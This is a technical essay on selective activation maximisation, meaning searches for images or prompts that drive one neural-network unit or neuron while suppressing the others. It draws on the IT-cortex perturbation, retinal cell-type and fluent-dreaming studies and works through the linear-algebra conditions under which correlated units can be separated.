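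This justification works for an output layer, because training has made its softmax values approximate class probabilities. A hidden layer's softmax values aren't trained to approximate any probability, so softmax is just a convenient formula for comparing units there, and other formulas are equally justified.

Log-softmax isn't the best choice for every search either. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared seven objectives for making a classifier assign a chosen label. Cross-entropy, which is negative log-softmax, gave the worst results, and the best objective was better by a factor of three. But an attack is better the less it changes the image, and the size of the change doesn't matter in a search that starts from noise.

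### The size of the layer

The same softmax score means different things in layers of different sizes. If all the other units are at 0, each adds $e^0 = 1$ to the sum, and

$$s_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{e^{a_t} + n - 1}$$

When every off-target unit is silent, the target needs an activation of $\ln(n-1)$ to score 0.5. This is $\ln 37 = 3.6$ in a layer of 38 units, which is comparable to the populations recorded in V4, and $\ln 4095 = 8.3$ in a layer of 4,096. A score of 0.9 requires an activation 2.2 higher in either case. A lower score in a larger layer is therefore not evidence of poorer selectivity.

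Layer size also affects the search. Suppose the target is at 6 and one rival at 5, as in image A, but the other 4,094 units of the layer are at 0. These silent units add 4,094 to the softmax denominator, far more than the rival's 148. The softmax values are 0.087 for the target and 0.032 for the rival. If the silent units have no gradient, as happens when the layer has cut them off at zero, the log-softmax gradient is $0.91\,g_t - 0.03\,g_2$. The target has nearly 30 times the rival's weight, so log-softmax is almost the same as raw activation maximisation in this layer. The strongest rival still has the largest weight of any rival, but the silent units make that weight small.

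One remedy is to multiply all the activations by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 3, the target and the rival in this example get almost equal weights again. As the constant grows, the softmax weights concentrate on the strongest rival. Another remedy is to include only the most relevant rivals, such as the 37 units that correlate most with the target, but the result then gives no information about the units left out.

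### Suppressing, clamping and the off-target budget

All the objectives so far suppress the other units: a lower activation never makes the score worse. To clamp them instead, one penalises departures from a reference value $r_j$ in either direction:

$$a_t - \lambda \sum_{j \neq t} (a_j - r_j)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how heavily a departure from the reference is penalised. If the reference is 2 for both rivals, image B has a squared error of 8, because both of its rivals are at 0. A third image with activations (3, 2, 2) has no error. It is better than B under clamping, but worse under the strongest-rival difference, where it scores 1 against B's 3. An experimenter would normally use suppression to picture what only the target responds to, while clamping suits changing one unit and leaving the rest of the layer as it was.

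A budget tolerates some off-target activity and penalises only the excess:

$$a_t - \lambda \sum_{j \neq t} \max(0,\; a_j - b)$$

With a budget $b$ of 1 and a penalty $\lambda$ of 10, image A scores $6 - 10 \times 4 = -34$ and image B scores 3. With a budget of 5, A incurs no penalty and scores 6, which is higher than B's 3. A also scores higher than B if the budget stays at 1 but $\lambda$ is only 0.5, because its score is then 4. The budget works as a limit only if the penalty is large compared with anything the target could gain when the budget is exceeded.

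Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, combined clamping with a budget in the IT experiments that altered ordinary photographs. The reference for each site was its predicted response to the unaltered photograph. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the $n$ sites' predicted responses when the search adds an alteration $\delta$ to photograph $x$. The chosen direction $\hat{u}$ is a list of $n$ numbers with length 1. To target only the first of seven sites, it is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The movement along the chosen direction is the dot product $\Delta \cdot \hat{u}$, and whatever remains is movement at right angles to it:

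$$d_{\text{off}} = \frac{\lVert \Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u} \rVert}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The search minimises

$$L = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat{u}}{1000}\right)^2 + 10^6 \max(0,\; d_{\text{off}} - b)$$

The first term falls as the intended movement grows. Its minimum lies at 1,000 standard deviations, which no site could reach, so the search always gains from moving further. The second term is zero while the off-target movement stays within the budget $b$. (The update rule in the paper adds the gradient of $L$, which would increase the loss. To minimise it, the search has to subtract the gradient.)

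Suppose an alteration raises the target by 3 standard deviations, raises one neighbour by 0.6, lowers another by 0.6, and leaves the other four sites alone. The length of the off-target movement is 0.85, and dividing by $\sqrt{6}$ gives 0.35. With a budget of 0.5, the largest the team used, the loss is 0.994, slightly below the unaltered photograph's loss of 1. With a budget of 0.1, the smallest, the excess of 0.25 adds about 246,000 to the loss. The intended movement lowers the loss by only 0.006, so the budget is in practice a hard limit on the predicted responses.

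However, the formula limits only the root mean square of the changes at the off-target sites, not the change at each one. With seven sites and a budget of 0.5, one of the six neighbours may move by 1.22 standard deviations if the other five stay still. That is 61% of its natural operating range, which Gaziv and colleagues take here as two standard deviations. They describe the budgets as holding every off-target site to between 5% and 25% of that range, which would be true if the sites shared the movement equally. Limiting the largest single change instead of the root mean square would give the guarantee that their description suggests.

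With a budget of exactly zero for off-target movement, Gaziv and colleagues could find no alteration that moved the target. They attribute this to correlations between the sites, but the objective itself may be partly responsible. With no budget, an off-target movement of a hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation adds 10 to the loss, while moving the target by a whole standard deviation reduces it by only 0.002. Almost any step of practical size would therefore increase the loss, even if some image moved only the target.

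The team also tried to find one alteration that would work on every photograph, by penalising differences between the alterations. As they increased this penalty, the predicted change in the target fell to zero. The search therefore has to be run separately for each photograph, and it finds a way to raise the target from that photograph, whereas activation maximisation produces a single picture to summarise a unit.

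### Putting the units on one scale

Raw activations have no common scale, which affects every formula that compares units. In the IT experiments, three of the sites responded to unaltered photographs at 54–294, 78–223 and 27–164 spikes per second. Images built for the third site drove it to 152 on average, a rate the first site can exceed on an ordinary photograph. A formula that subtracts the strongest rival's raw firing rate from the target's could therefore count a successful image for the third site as a failure.

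The usual correction measures each unit against its own behaviour:

$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ come from a stated set of images. After this step, 1 means one standard deviation above average for every unit. This can exaggerate small activations in units that are nearly always silent. If a unit's standard deviation is 0.01, a trivial activation of 0.05 becomes 5, and the search will strongly favour inputs that remove it. The choice of images also matters, because an antelope unit's activation varies much more across animal photographs than across photographs of kitchens.

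Rescaling the layer as a whole leaves a unit whose activations are usually large just as dominant as before. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), for example, divides the strongest-rival difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs. Adding a constant to all the outputs or multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the result, which is useful when comparing classifiers whose outputs have different ranges. The ratio would also make a bad selective objective. With the sign chosen to favour the target, image A scores $1/5 = 0.2$ and image B scores 1, but activations of (6, 5, 5) also score 1, because the numerator and denominator are both 1. The measure was designed for pushing an image out of its class, where a close runner-up is welcome.

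The rescaled coordinates in the main IT results come from whitening, which gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the others over the chosen images. Gaziv and colleagues used whitening to average over populations of sites with different ranges and correlations, but it changes the meaning of "only this unit".

Suppose two standardised units have a response correlation of 0.8 and are whitened in the way that keeps the new axes closest to the old ones. A movement of 1 along the first new axis, with none along the second, raises the first unit by 0.89 and the second by 0.45. This movement is perfectly selective in whitened coordinates, but it raises the second unit half as much as the first. Conversely, raising the first unit by 1 while leaving the second unchanged is a movement of 1.49 along the first new axis and −0.75 along the second, and a search in whitened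 coordinates would penalise the −0.75 as off-target movement.

The coordinates also depend on the images used to estimate the correlations. Gaziv and colleagues whitened the model's outputs using its predictions for 10,000 photographs, but whitened the monkeys' recordings using responses to about 50, so the same axis may represent slightly different mixtures of sites in the prediction and the measurement. In two of their four experiments on combinations of sites, they scaled each site separately when building the images but analysed the recordings in whitened coordinates, so they optimised the images for a slightly different direction from the one they scored.

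## What has been found when artificial networks are searched this way?

Unlike experiments on monkeys, searching an artificial network takes no electrodes and no predictive model, because a program can compute the exact gradient of every unit. The main results with selective objectives still cover only output units, two hidden channels in one image classifier, and averages over groups of modelled neurons. In these cases the search can usually make the target the most active unit. None of these experiments measures how active each unit in a hidden layer can become while the others stay below a stated limit.

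### Class outputs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) were the first to build images for the classes of an ImageNet classifier, and they left the other classes out of the objective. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they started from a blank image and maximised the raw score of one class, minus a penalty on the squared pixel values. They avoided softmax because a search can raise a class's softmax value just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

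They also tried softmax and wrote only that the results "were not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation. This evidence is weak because it comes from one network, and they neither printed the softmax images nor gave the scores of the other classes. The vanishing gradient of plain softmax could have produced the same poor images, especially in a search that starts from a blank image, where no class is ahead.

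Simonyan and colleagues wanted an image that represented one class, so lowering the other classes' scores did not help them. Someone who wants to distinguish the hartebeest unit from the impala unit needs an image that both activates the first and suppresses the second.

Three years later, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* included the other classes in the objective again by using the log-softmax output of the classifier, AlexNet. It also used a generator network and a learned prior. For the "volcano" class, the team ran ten searches of 200 steps each and kept the image from every step where the class probability was at least 0.97. These images showed dormant and erupting volcanoes, with one peak or two, above forests or glaciers. The search therefore did not converge on a single picture, even though the volcano class had to be far more probable than the other 999.

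The prior had to be very weak for this to work. The team weighted the log-softmax gradient at 1 and the prior's gradient at 0.00001. When they increased the prior's weight, the images became more generic and less like the chosen class. A prior can therefore undo the selectivity that the rest of the objective creates.

Google's Inception network, a second classifier that was not used in the search, gave the intended label to 59.6% of the class images, compared with 76.1% of real ImageNet photographs. Some of the shortfall must come from poor images, but some may come from images that single out a class in AlexNet but not in another network trained on the same categories. If an image separates two units in one network, a separate test is needed to show whether it separates their counterparts in another.

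### Two hidden channels in AlexNet

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* also generated images for two channels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which earlier work had identified as a face detector and a text detector. The procedure was the same as for volcanoes, with ten searches, 2,000 images and a cut-off of 0.97, except that the team computed the softmax over all the channels at one position in the layer.

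The softmax cut-off of 0.97 is demanding. The target channel must exceed every other channel at the chosen position by at least 3.5, and if the layer's other 255 channels are all at zero, it must reach 9.0. The images that passed are therefore selective in that the target channel dominates the layer at that position.

However, the filter doesn't check any other position. An image of a face can pass even if it activates a hair channel at the top and a collar channel at the bottom as strongly as it activates the face channel in the middle. If the unit of interest is a channel's average over the whole map, passing the filter doesn't show that the other units had low activations.

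It is also not entirely clear what the search maximised. The paper recommends log-softmax and uses it for classes, but it describes the hidden-unit images as conditioned on the neuron's activation and gives no formula. The team may have searched for high activation alone, then used softmax to choose among the results. That method would show whether a search for high activation happens to produce selective images, but not how selective an image could be if the search optimised for selectivity.

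For the face channel, the surviving images included human faces from many angles, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. The houses are the most informative result of the experiment, because they met the same strict standard as the faces. A labeller who saw only the best image would probably write "face", which would be wrong for the houses. So even if a unit dominates all the other channels at one position, it may not respond to just one easily named thing.

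The team presents these results as pictures, and the captions omit both the number of images that passed the filter and the share of ordinary face photographs that would have passed it. Without that share, one can't tell whether the search achieved anything that using ordinary portraits would not. The two channels were also unusually promising targets because researchers already had names for them, so results for all 256 channels could look quite different.

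### Contrasts between groups of modelled neurons

Neuroscientists have applied the same objective to groups of cells. In *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024) write that driving one neuron while suppressing all others is often impossible in practice, because a population contains several neurons of the same type, which respond similarly. They therefore look for a stimulus that drives one type of cell and suppresses the other types. They don't measure how often it is impossible to drive a single neuron alone.

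For a cluster $c$ among $K$ clusters, the stimulus maximises

$$J_c(x) = \log \frac{e^{\bar r_c(x)/\tau}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\bar r_k(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar r_k(x)$ is the average predicted response of the neurons in cluster $k$. The constant $\tau$, which Burg and colleagues set to 1.6, controls how strongly the most active of the other clusters dominate the penalty. Apart from $\tau$ and the factor $1/K$, the score is a log-softmax. The factor makes the score 0 when all clusters respond equally, and the score cannot exceed $\ln K$.

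Nobody knows in advance which neurons belong together, so the algorithm has to find the clusters and the stimuli at the same time. It first assigns neurons to clusters at random. Then it optimises one stimulus for each cluster, moves every neuron to the cluster whose stimulus drives it most, and repeats both steps until no neuron moves. After that, it tries splitting clusters and keeps a split only if the average score over all clusters improves.

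An idealised example illustrates this rule. Suppose there are 17 clusters and each stimulus drives its own cluster strongly while the rest stay silent, so that every score is close to $\ln 17 = 2.83$. If one cluster contains two kinds of cell that stimuli can drive separately, splitting it raises the average to $\ln 18 = 2.89$. If the two halves respond identically, any stimulus that drives one also drives the other, so both score only 2.20. The average over the 18 clusters falls to 2.81, and the algorithm rejects the split.

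In this method, two cells therefore belong to the same type when the search finds no stimulus that usefully separates them. This definition is sensible, but it partly guarantees that the resulting types can be separated. Independent evidence for the types has to come from cells that the algorithm didn't use and from classifications made in other ways.

Burg and colleagues provided both for the mouse retina. They had 2,448 ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, and an earlier classification had labelled these cells as belonging to 17 types. They optimised the stimuli, short two-colour videos, on 80% of the cells and tested them on the rest. The resulting clusters largely recovered known types. The labels are imperfect because a classifier assigned them. The team had also removed cells with very uncertain labels and types with fewer than 50 cells.

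They also applied the method to 167 ganglion cells from a marmoset's retina and 1,030 neurons from macaque V4, and report meaningful clusters in both. The marmoset recordings have no established fine-grained classification, and the V4 labels came from clustering images that had been optimised for single neurons. Agreement with the V4 labels offers some support for the clusters, but it isn't an independent biological check.

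Burg and colleagues optimised the stimuli on predictive models and measured the models' responses to them, so these results concern artificial networks more than they might seem to. To estimate how quickly the stimuli could identify a cell's type, they added simulated noise to the predicted responses and found the method about 20% faster than traditional methods. The held-out cells were not used in the stimulus search, but their responses still came from the same kind of model.

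The method also centres each stimulus on each neuron's own receptive field, which is possible in a model but not with a screen in front of an animal. A stimulus therefore can't score well for a cluster merely because that cluster's receptive fields cover a different part of the image. However, no single image would produce the scored pattern of responses in the real population. Because the objective averages responses over each cluster, a few cells in another cluster can also respond strongly without adding much to the penalty.

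Contrasting groups of neurons works best when the groups are distinct. Discrete functional types are well established in the retina, but neurons in mouse visual cortex may lie on a continuum. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, note that earlier attempts to cluster these cortical neurons, using the weights that predictive models assign to each one, had produced no well-separated clusters. They added a training term that rewards clustering, which made the clusters more consistent from one training run to the next while predictions stayed about as accurate. This consistency is weak evidence that discrete types exist, because the training itself rewards clustering. If the neurons lie on a continuum, any boundary between two groups will have near-identical neurons on either side, and no stimulus will separate those neurons well.

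Nellen and colleagues also showed, using artificial data, that a model's weights can form clusters that no stimulus can separate. They simulated 2,500 linear neurons, each with 30 inputs. In 2,000 of the neurons every weight was close to 1, and in the other 500 every weight was close to 1.5. The two groups are easy to tell apart by their weights. But any stimulus that drives the first group appreciably will drive the second about 1.5 times as strongly, so no stimulus can activate only the first group.

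Whole brain regions differ from one another much more than neighbouring neurons do, and searching for images that drive one region gives some selectivity even without a penalty for driving the others. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) modelled human brain scans using features from many layers of an image classifier, then built images to drive each of five visual regions. They note that the method could also optimise against a property, but they tested only maximisation. In each of two volunteers, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images built for the others. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one volunteer and in one for the other.

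This comparison tests whether a region responds most to its own images. Unlike a one-hot test, it doesn't check whether those images produce little response in the other regions. Suppose region A responds at 5 to its own image and 4 to B's, while region B responds at 7 to its own image and 6 to A's. Both regions pass this comparison, even though A's image activates B more than it activates A.

### The stand-in monkey

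Searching an artificial network directly avoids a source of error in the inferior temporal experiments, which used fitted weights to predict how neurons would respond. Gaziv and colleagues built a stand-in monkey from units of their own image network. Errors in the fitted weights alone made the ratio of intended to unintended change five times lower than predicted, even with fitting data on the scale of ImageNet.

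Such errors could arise when two features of the network, $f_2$ and $f_3$, rise and fall together on nearly every photograph, and an off-target unit depends on $f_2$ alone. Fitting with a penalty on squared weights, which favours many small weights over a few large ones, will give something close to $0.5f_2 + 0.5f_3$. This prediction is almost perfect on photographs. But a search that has to keep this unit's response constant can raise $f_2$ by 2 and lower $f_3$ by 2. The predicted change is 0, but the actual change is 2. Adding photographs helps only if the two features vary separately in some of them, and a search for extreme images readily finds combinations that no photograph contains.

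A search that uses the network's own gradients needs no fitted model of the units, so the activation it computes for an off-target unit is that unit's actual activation. If the search still fails to suppress a neighbouring unit, a bad prediction can't be the cause. The search may have got stuck, the range of permitted inputs may have been too narrow, or the units may be impossible to separate.

The fitted models are themselves artificial networks, so a prediction about the monkey is also a direct measurement of the model. This makes the work of Gaziv and colleagues one of the more systematic studies of separability in an artificial network. For ten outputs, they listed all 637 combinations in which one to five outputs should rise by equal amounts while the others stay constant. For each combination, they measured how far the search, starting from 50 photographs, could move the model's outputs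 without exceeding the off-target budget.

How far the outputs could be moved depended heavily on the combination. Among the targets later tested in monkeys, the average predicted movement ranged from about 4 to 10 standard deviations. A larger budget allowed more movement, so no single figure describes how separable an output is. In a smaller test with seven outputs, raising one output worked better than lowering it. If this holds more widely, suppressing a neighbour below its usual level would be harder than raising a target, and an objective that only clamps the neighbours would be easier to meet.

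A typical hidden layer has hundreds or thousands of units, far more than the ten outputs here, and each additional unit adds a constraint to the search. The team also worked mostly in whitened coordinates, where a single "output" can be a mixture of several of the original outputs. The design would still apply directly to hidden units.

### Why text is harder to search

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its units also have gradients, but a program can't use them to change a token in small steps, as it can with a pixel's brightness. It can instead smoothly adjust the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The result usually matches no real token, however, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the activation.

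It is also impossible to try every prompt. Pythia-12B, an openly available language model with 12 billion parameters, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{56}$ possible prompts of 12 tokens.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. Their method maximises

$$a_i(t) - \lambda\, C(t)$$

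where $a_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on prompt $t$, and $C(t)$ is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. The second term does for text what an image prior does for pictures. Eight values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 10, run side by side, so one search yields a range of prompts from fairly natural to unreadable.

At each step the program holds eight prompts. For every position in each prompt, the gradient estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the score, and the program keeps the best 512. It then makes 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped for a candidate from these lists, and runs all 256 new prompts through the model to get their true scores. It keeps the best prompt for each $\lambda$. A run has 300 steps, and every 30 steps the program discards all but one prompt and restarts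 from that one, in case the search has got stuck.

The program has to check the true scores because the gradient describes small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. Even with this check, searches get stuck. If a useful word consists of two tokens, swapping in either one alone produces nonsense, so the program never reaches the word. A penalty on other neurons would probably make this worse. In an image, a single small step can change different pixels to raise the target neuron's activation and lower the others'. In text, a swap that raises the target's activation might also raise another neuron's, and the program would have to accept a worse score before a second swap could lower it again.

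Thompson and colleagues measured how much the search's results vary by running it 60 times for one neuron in layer 10, each time from different random tokens. The highest activation found in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can underestimate the neuron's maximum by more than a factor of four. Among reasonably fluent prompts, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6.

The unlucky run would also have given the wrong idea of what the neuron responds to. Above an activation of 5, the neuron responded almost only to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "eg", including the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Below 5, many unrelated prompts activated it. The strongest prompts often combined two such phrases, as in "ie example, if", which people seldom write. At similar fluency, the search found prompts with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the best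 passages in 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

This objective has no term for other neurons. A layer with thousands of neurons may well contain others that respond to "for example", and the prompts would activate those too. The experiment shows what excites the neuron, but not whether any input excites only that neuron.

### A selective search over output tokens

Thompson and colleagues did use a selective objective for the model's output units, which score each possible next token. They maximised the target's score minus the highest score among the other units, of which there are about 50,000. A positive difference means the target scores higher than all of them. They also rejected any prompt containing the target word, because otherwise the search often just repeated it.

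The table gives three points from each target's results. Perplexity is another way of stating cross-entropy, and lower values mean more natural text. An average 12-token passage from the model's training data has a perplexity of about 40, and one a standard deviation less predictable has about 121.

| Target token | Most fluent prompt: perplexity, lead | Most fluent prompt with a positive lead | Largest lead found |
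|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 72, −1.58 | 91, 0.97 | 18,840, 4.62 |
| AI | 46, −6.66 | 128, 2.85 | 10,989, 4.54 |
| grand | 47, −2.25 | 115, 3.48 | 1,481, 4.87 |

Each of the three target tokens can be made more probable than its strongest rival, by a factor of roughly 90 to 130 at best. None of the most fluent prompts manages this. Success therefore depends on how natural the text has to be, and accepting only prompts of average fluency would have meant failure for all three tokens. For "dog", the prompt "can quickly startle a" left another token ahead, but changing "a" to "your" put "dog" first.

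These results cover three chosen words with two runs each, so they don't establish a success rate for the whole vocabulary. Output units are also an easier case than hidden ones, because training rewards the model for scoring one token above the rest but doesn't directly push hidden neurons to differ from one another.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to split a layer's activity into features with clearer individual meanings, which would make those features natural targets for a selective search. Thompson and colleagues did not apply their method to these features, but called doing so a very valuable direction.

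### Covering a whole layer

A simple way to test a whole hidden layer would be to synthesise a selective image for each unit and count how many other units are more active than the target. This would measure only the target's rank, so an image would still pass if another unit reached 99% of the target's activation.

A fuller measurement would standardise the units, set a limit on the others' activation, and record the highest activation each target reaches within that limit. The computing is not a serious obstacle. The AlexNet layer with the face channel would need 256 searches, or a few thousand with repeated starts. Text would take more computing but is still possible. One of Thompson and colleagues' runs took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. A layer of Pythia-12B has 20,480 neurons of the kind they studied, so one run for each would take 47 days. Sixty runs for each, to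 allow for bad luck, would take nearly eight years on one processor or about a month on a hundred. Penalising the other neurons would add little to this, because running a prompt through the model computes the whole layer's activations anyway.

For natural text, scanning existing passages may work nearly as well as searching for new ones. Thompson and colleagues compared the two methods on 350 random directions in the model's activations, 50 at each of seven layers. The search produced the highest values when fluency was not limited. When they restricted it to prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, the best passages from 100 million tokens scored slightly higher than the prompts it found. A single scan can also record every unit in a layer at once, so one could look up the passage in which each neuron was most active while all the others stayed below their limits. This would give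 a minimum for how separable each neuron is, but it would miss odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which may be the only inputs that separate some neurons.

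## What decides whether correlated units can be separated?

Two units' activations can correlate over a set of photographs because the units respond to different properties that usually appear together, such as beaks and feathers. A picture of a beak without feathers would separate them. Units can also correlate because they respond to the same property, and then a picture that activates one activates the other. The correlation may be 0.9 in either case, so an experimenter can't use it to judge whether a selective search is likely to work. That depends on how each unit's activation is computed from the input and on which inputs the search may use.

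### Co-occurring properties and overlapping weights

Two linear units can be easy to separate even when their responses correlate strongly. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they correlate at 0.9 across a data set. Unit A computes $x_1$ and unit B computes $x_2$, so their responses also correlate at 0.9. Yet the input (1, 0) gives a response of 1 in A and 0 in B. Holding B at 0 doesn't limit how strongly an input can drive A, because their weights don't overlap.

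Now suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the overlap is in the weights. Each unit has a weight vector of length 1, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The response correlation equals $c$, so a cosine of 0.9 again gives a correlation of 0.9. To clamp B at zero, the input must be at right angles to $w_B$. The best such input is proportional to $w_A - c\,w_B$, which is A's weight vector minus the part that lies along B's. Scaled to length 1, it gives A a response of

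$$\max_{\lVert x \rVert = 1,\; w_B \cdot x = 0} w_A \cdot x = \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

A could reach 1 without the clamp, but with it A reaches 0.87 when $c$ is 0.5, 0.44 when $c$ is 0.9, and 0.14 when $c$ is 0.99. Driving A while clamping B is impossible only when the cosine is exactly 1 or −1. But at 0.99 the input would have to be seven times as large to bring A back to 1, and pixel values have a maximum. At that cosine, a small off-target budget that lets B rise to 0.1 allows A to reach 0.24 instead of 0.14.

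A low response correlation does not guarantee easy separation either. Suppose A computes $x_1$ and B computes $x_1 + x_2$, in a data set where $x_2$ equals $-x_1$ plus independent noise. B's activation is just the noise, so it is uncorrelated with A's. But an input that raises only $x_1$ raises both activations equally, and the cosine between the units' weights is 0.71.

The image prior can make co-occurring properties as hard to separate as overlapping weights. If the original pair of inputs follows a normal distribution, the input (3, 3) is about 170 million times as probable as (3, 0), so a prior that rejects improbable inputs will reject (3, 0). If the search may use only inputs above some fixed probability density, clamping B leaves A with a fraction $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of the response it could otherwise reach, where $r$ is the response correlation. This is the cosine formula with $r$ in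 place of $c$. A correlation of 0.9, which had no effect on A's maximum response without the prior, now reduces it by 56%.

### Several neighbours at once

With more neighbours, the target has to escape all of them with a single input. Clamping every neighbour at zero fails exactly when the target's weight vector is a linear combination of the others':

$$w_t = \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j w_j$$

If the target's weights $w_t$ are a linear combination of the neighbours' weights, any input that sets the neighbours' responses to zero also sets the target's response to zero. Otherwise, part of $w_t$ is at right angles to every neighbour's weights. An input in the direction of that part activates only the target, and the part's length is the highest target response that an input of length 1 can produce while the neighbours' responses stay at zero.

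Suppression is easier, because the neighbours' responses may go below zero. By Farkas' lemma, it fails exactly when the target's weight vector $w_t$ is a linear combination of the neighbours' weight vectors in which no coefficient $\lambda_j$ is negative. If such a combination exists and every neighbour's response is zero or negative, the target's response is a sum of terms that are zero or negative, so it can't be positive. If no such combination exists, $w_t$ lies outside the cone formed by all the non-negative combinations of the neighbours' weight vectors. A plane through the origin then separates $w_t$ from the cone, and the direction perpendicular to the plane, on the target's side, is an input that activates the target and no neighbour.

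Take $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and a third unit with weights $w_3 = w_1 + w_2$. The input (0, 1) activates the third unit while leaving the first at zero, and the input (1, 0) activates it while leaving the second at zero. No input activates the third unit while both neighbours stay at or below zero, because its response is the sum of theirs. An experimenter who tested one neighbour at a time would find that the third unit keeps 71% of its maximum response in each test, and might wrongly conclude that it can be separated from both at once. The first unit, however, can be separated from the other two, since the input (1, −1) gives the three units responses of 1, −1 and 0.

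If the target's weights are instead $w_1 - w_2$, clamping both neighbours at zero also holds the target at zero, but suppression works if the neighbours can go below zero. For example, the input (0, −1) puts the target at 1 and the neighbours at 0 and −1. If inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness measured from black, the only way to keep both neighbours at or below zero is to set both inputs to zero, which leaves the target at zero too.

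An off-target budget can make an inseparable target look separable, especially when the target combines many units. If the target's weights are the sum of 20 neighbours' weights and each neighbour may rise to 0.2, the target can reach 4. It would then look well separated, even though Farkas' lemma shows that no input can activate it while keeping all 20 neighbours at zero or below.

How many neighbours are too many? If the weights point in random directions and the units receive $d$ inputs, clamping fails as soon as there are $d$ neighbours, because their weights then span every possible direction. Suppression holds out for longer. For $N$ units in all, including the target, a theorem that J. G. Wendel published in 1962 gives the probability that some input separates the target:

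$$P = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

With 100 inputs, suppression works almost always in a layer of 150 units, half the time in a layer of 200, and about once in a thousand times in a layer of 250.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, far more than the number of units in most layers, so the number of inputs alone rarely rules out separation in an image network. In a language model, a layer can have more neurons than inputs. The 20,480 neurons in a layer of Pythia-12B all receive the same 5,120 numbers at each position in the text. If their weights were random and their thresholds zero, it would almost never be possible to suppress all of a neuron's neighbours. But trained weights aren't random, and thresholds matter a great deal.

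### From weights to gradients

A unit in a deep network has no fixed set of weights on the pixels, but near a given image its gradient can be used in their place. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the activation of unit $j$ by about $g_j \cdot \delta$, where $g_j$ is the unit's gradient. If the target's gradient and a neighbour's have a cosine of 0.9, a small step that leaves the neighbour unchanged can raise the target at most 44% as much as the best unrestricted step of the same size. If the target's gradient is a non-negative combination of the neighbours' gradients, then to first order no small step can raise the target without raising at least one neighbour.

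This result applies to one image only. Suppose the target computes $x_1 + x_2^2$ and its neighbour computes $x_1$. At (0, 0) both gradients are (1, 0), so the units look inseparable. But at (0, 1) the target outputs 1 and the neighbour outputs 0. Gradient ascent on their difference, $x_2^2$, would never leave (0, 0) because the gradient is zero there, but it would succeed from almost any other starting point.

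Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues on inferior temporal cortex are consistent with this account. No single alteration worked on every photograph, which they attribute to the highly non-linear relation between pixels and neural activity. Combinations of sites whose activity their model predicted would be easy to move were mostly also the easier ones in the monkeys, so the geometry was not peculiar to the model. The accuracy of the predicted order varied between experiments, though.

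A rectified unit, whose negative values the layer replaces with zero, has no gradient while it is off. A neighbour well below its threshold therefore doesn't constrain small changes to the image, so only the active neighbours matter at a given image. A larger change can still switch the neighbour on, and its gradient doesn't indicate when this will happen. If the target is off, the search has no gradient to follow. The usual solution is to start from an image that activates the target, or to maximise the target's weighted sum before rectification.

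Rectification also allows some separations that are impossible with linear units. The target with weights $w_1 - w_2$ can't be activated while linear neighbours are at exactly zero. If the neighbours are rectified, the input (0, −1) leaves both at 0 and drives the target to 1, which is a one-hot state. This works only for a reference value of zero. If the starting image puts the second neighbour at 3 and the experimenter wants to hold it there, rectification doesn't help.

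Thresholds can make it possible to drive a target unit without activating its neighbours, even when the target's weights are the sum of theirs. Suppose two neighbours output $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - 1)$, while the target outputs $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. The input (1, 1) leaves both neighbours at 0 and puts the target at 2. The thresholds work like a built-in off-target budget because each neighbour can receive some input before its output rises above 0.

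Looking at the weights can sometimes settle what no search could. Let $z_j$ be the weighted sum of unit $j$ before rectification, including its bias $b_j$, a constant that sets the threshold. If the target's weights on the previous layer are a combination of its neighbours' weights, then for every image

$$z_t = \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j z_j + \Big(b_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \lambda_j b_j\Big)$$

If no $\lambda_j$ is negative and the bracket is zero or negative, no image activates the target while its neighbours are off. A target whose weights don't meet these conditions may still be inseparable, because the earlier layers may be unable to produce the pattern that would separate it.

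### Superposition

Overlapping weights may be common because networks represent more properties of their inputs than they have units. *Toy Models of Superposition* and later work call such a property a feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so neurons have to respond to several features. This is called superposition. It works because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. Activating one feature then looks like slightly activating others, but if each feature appears in only a few inputs, two overlapping features are rarely active together.

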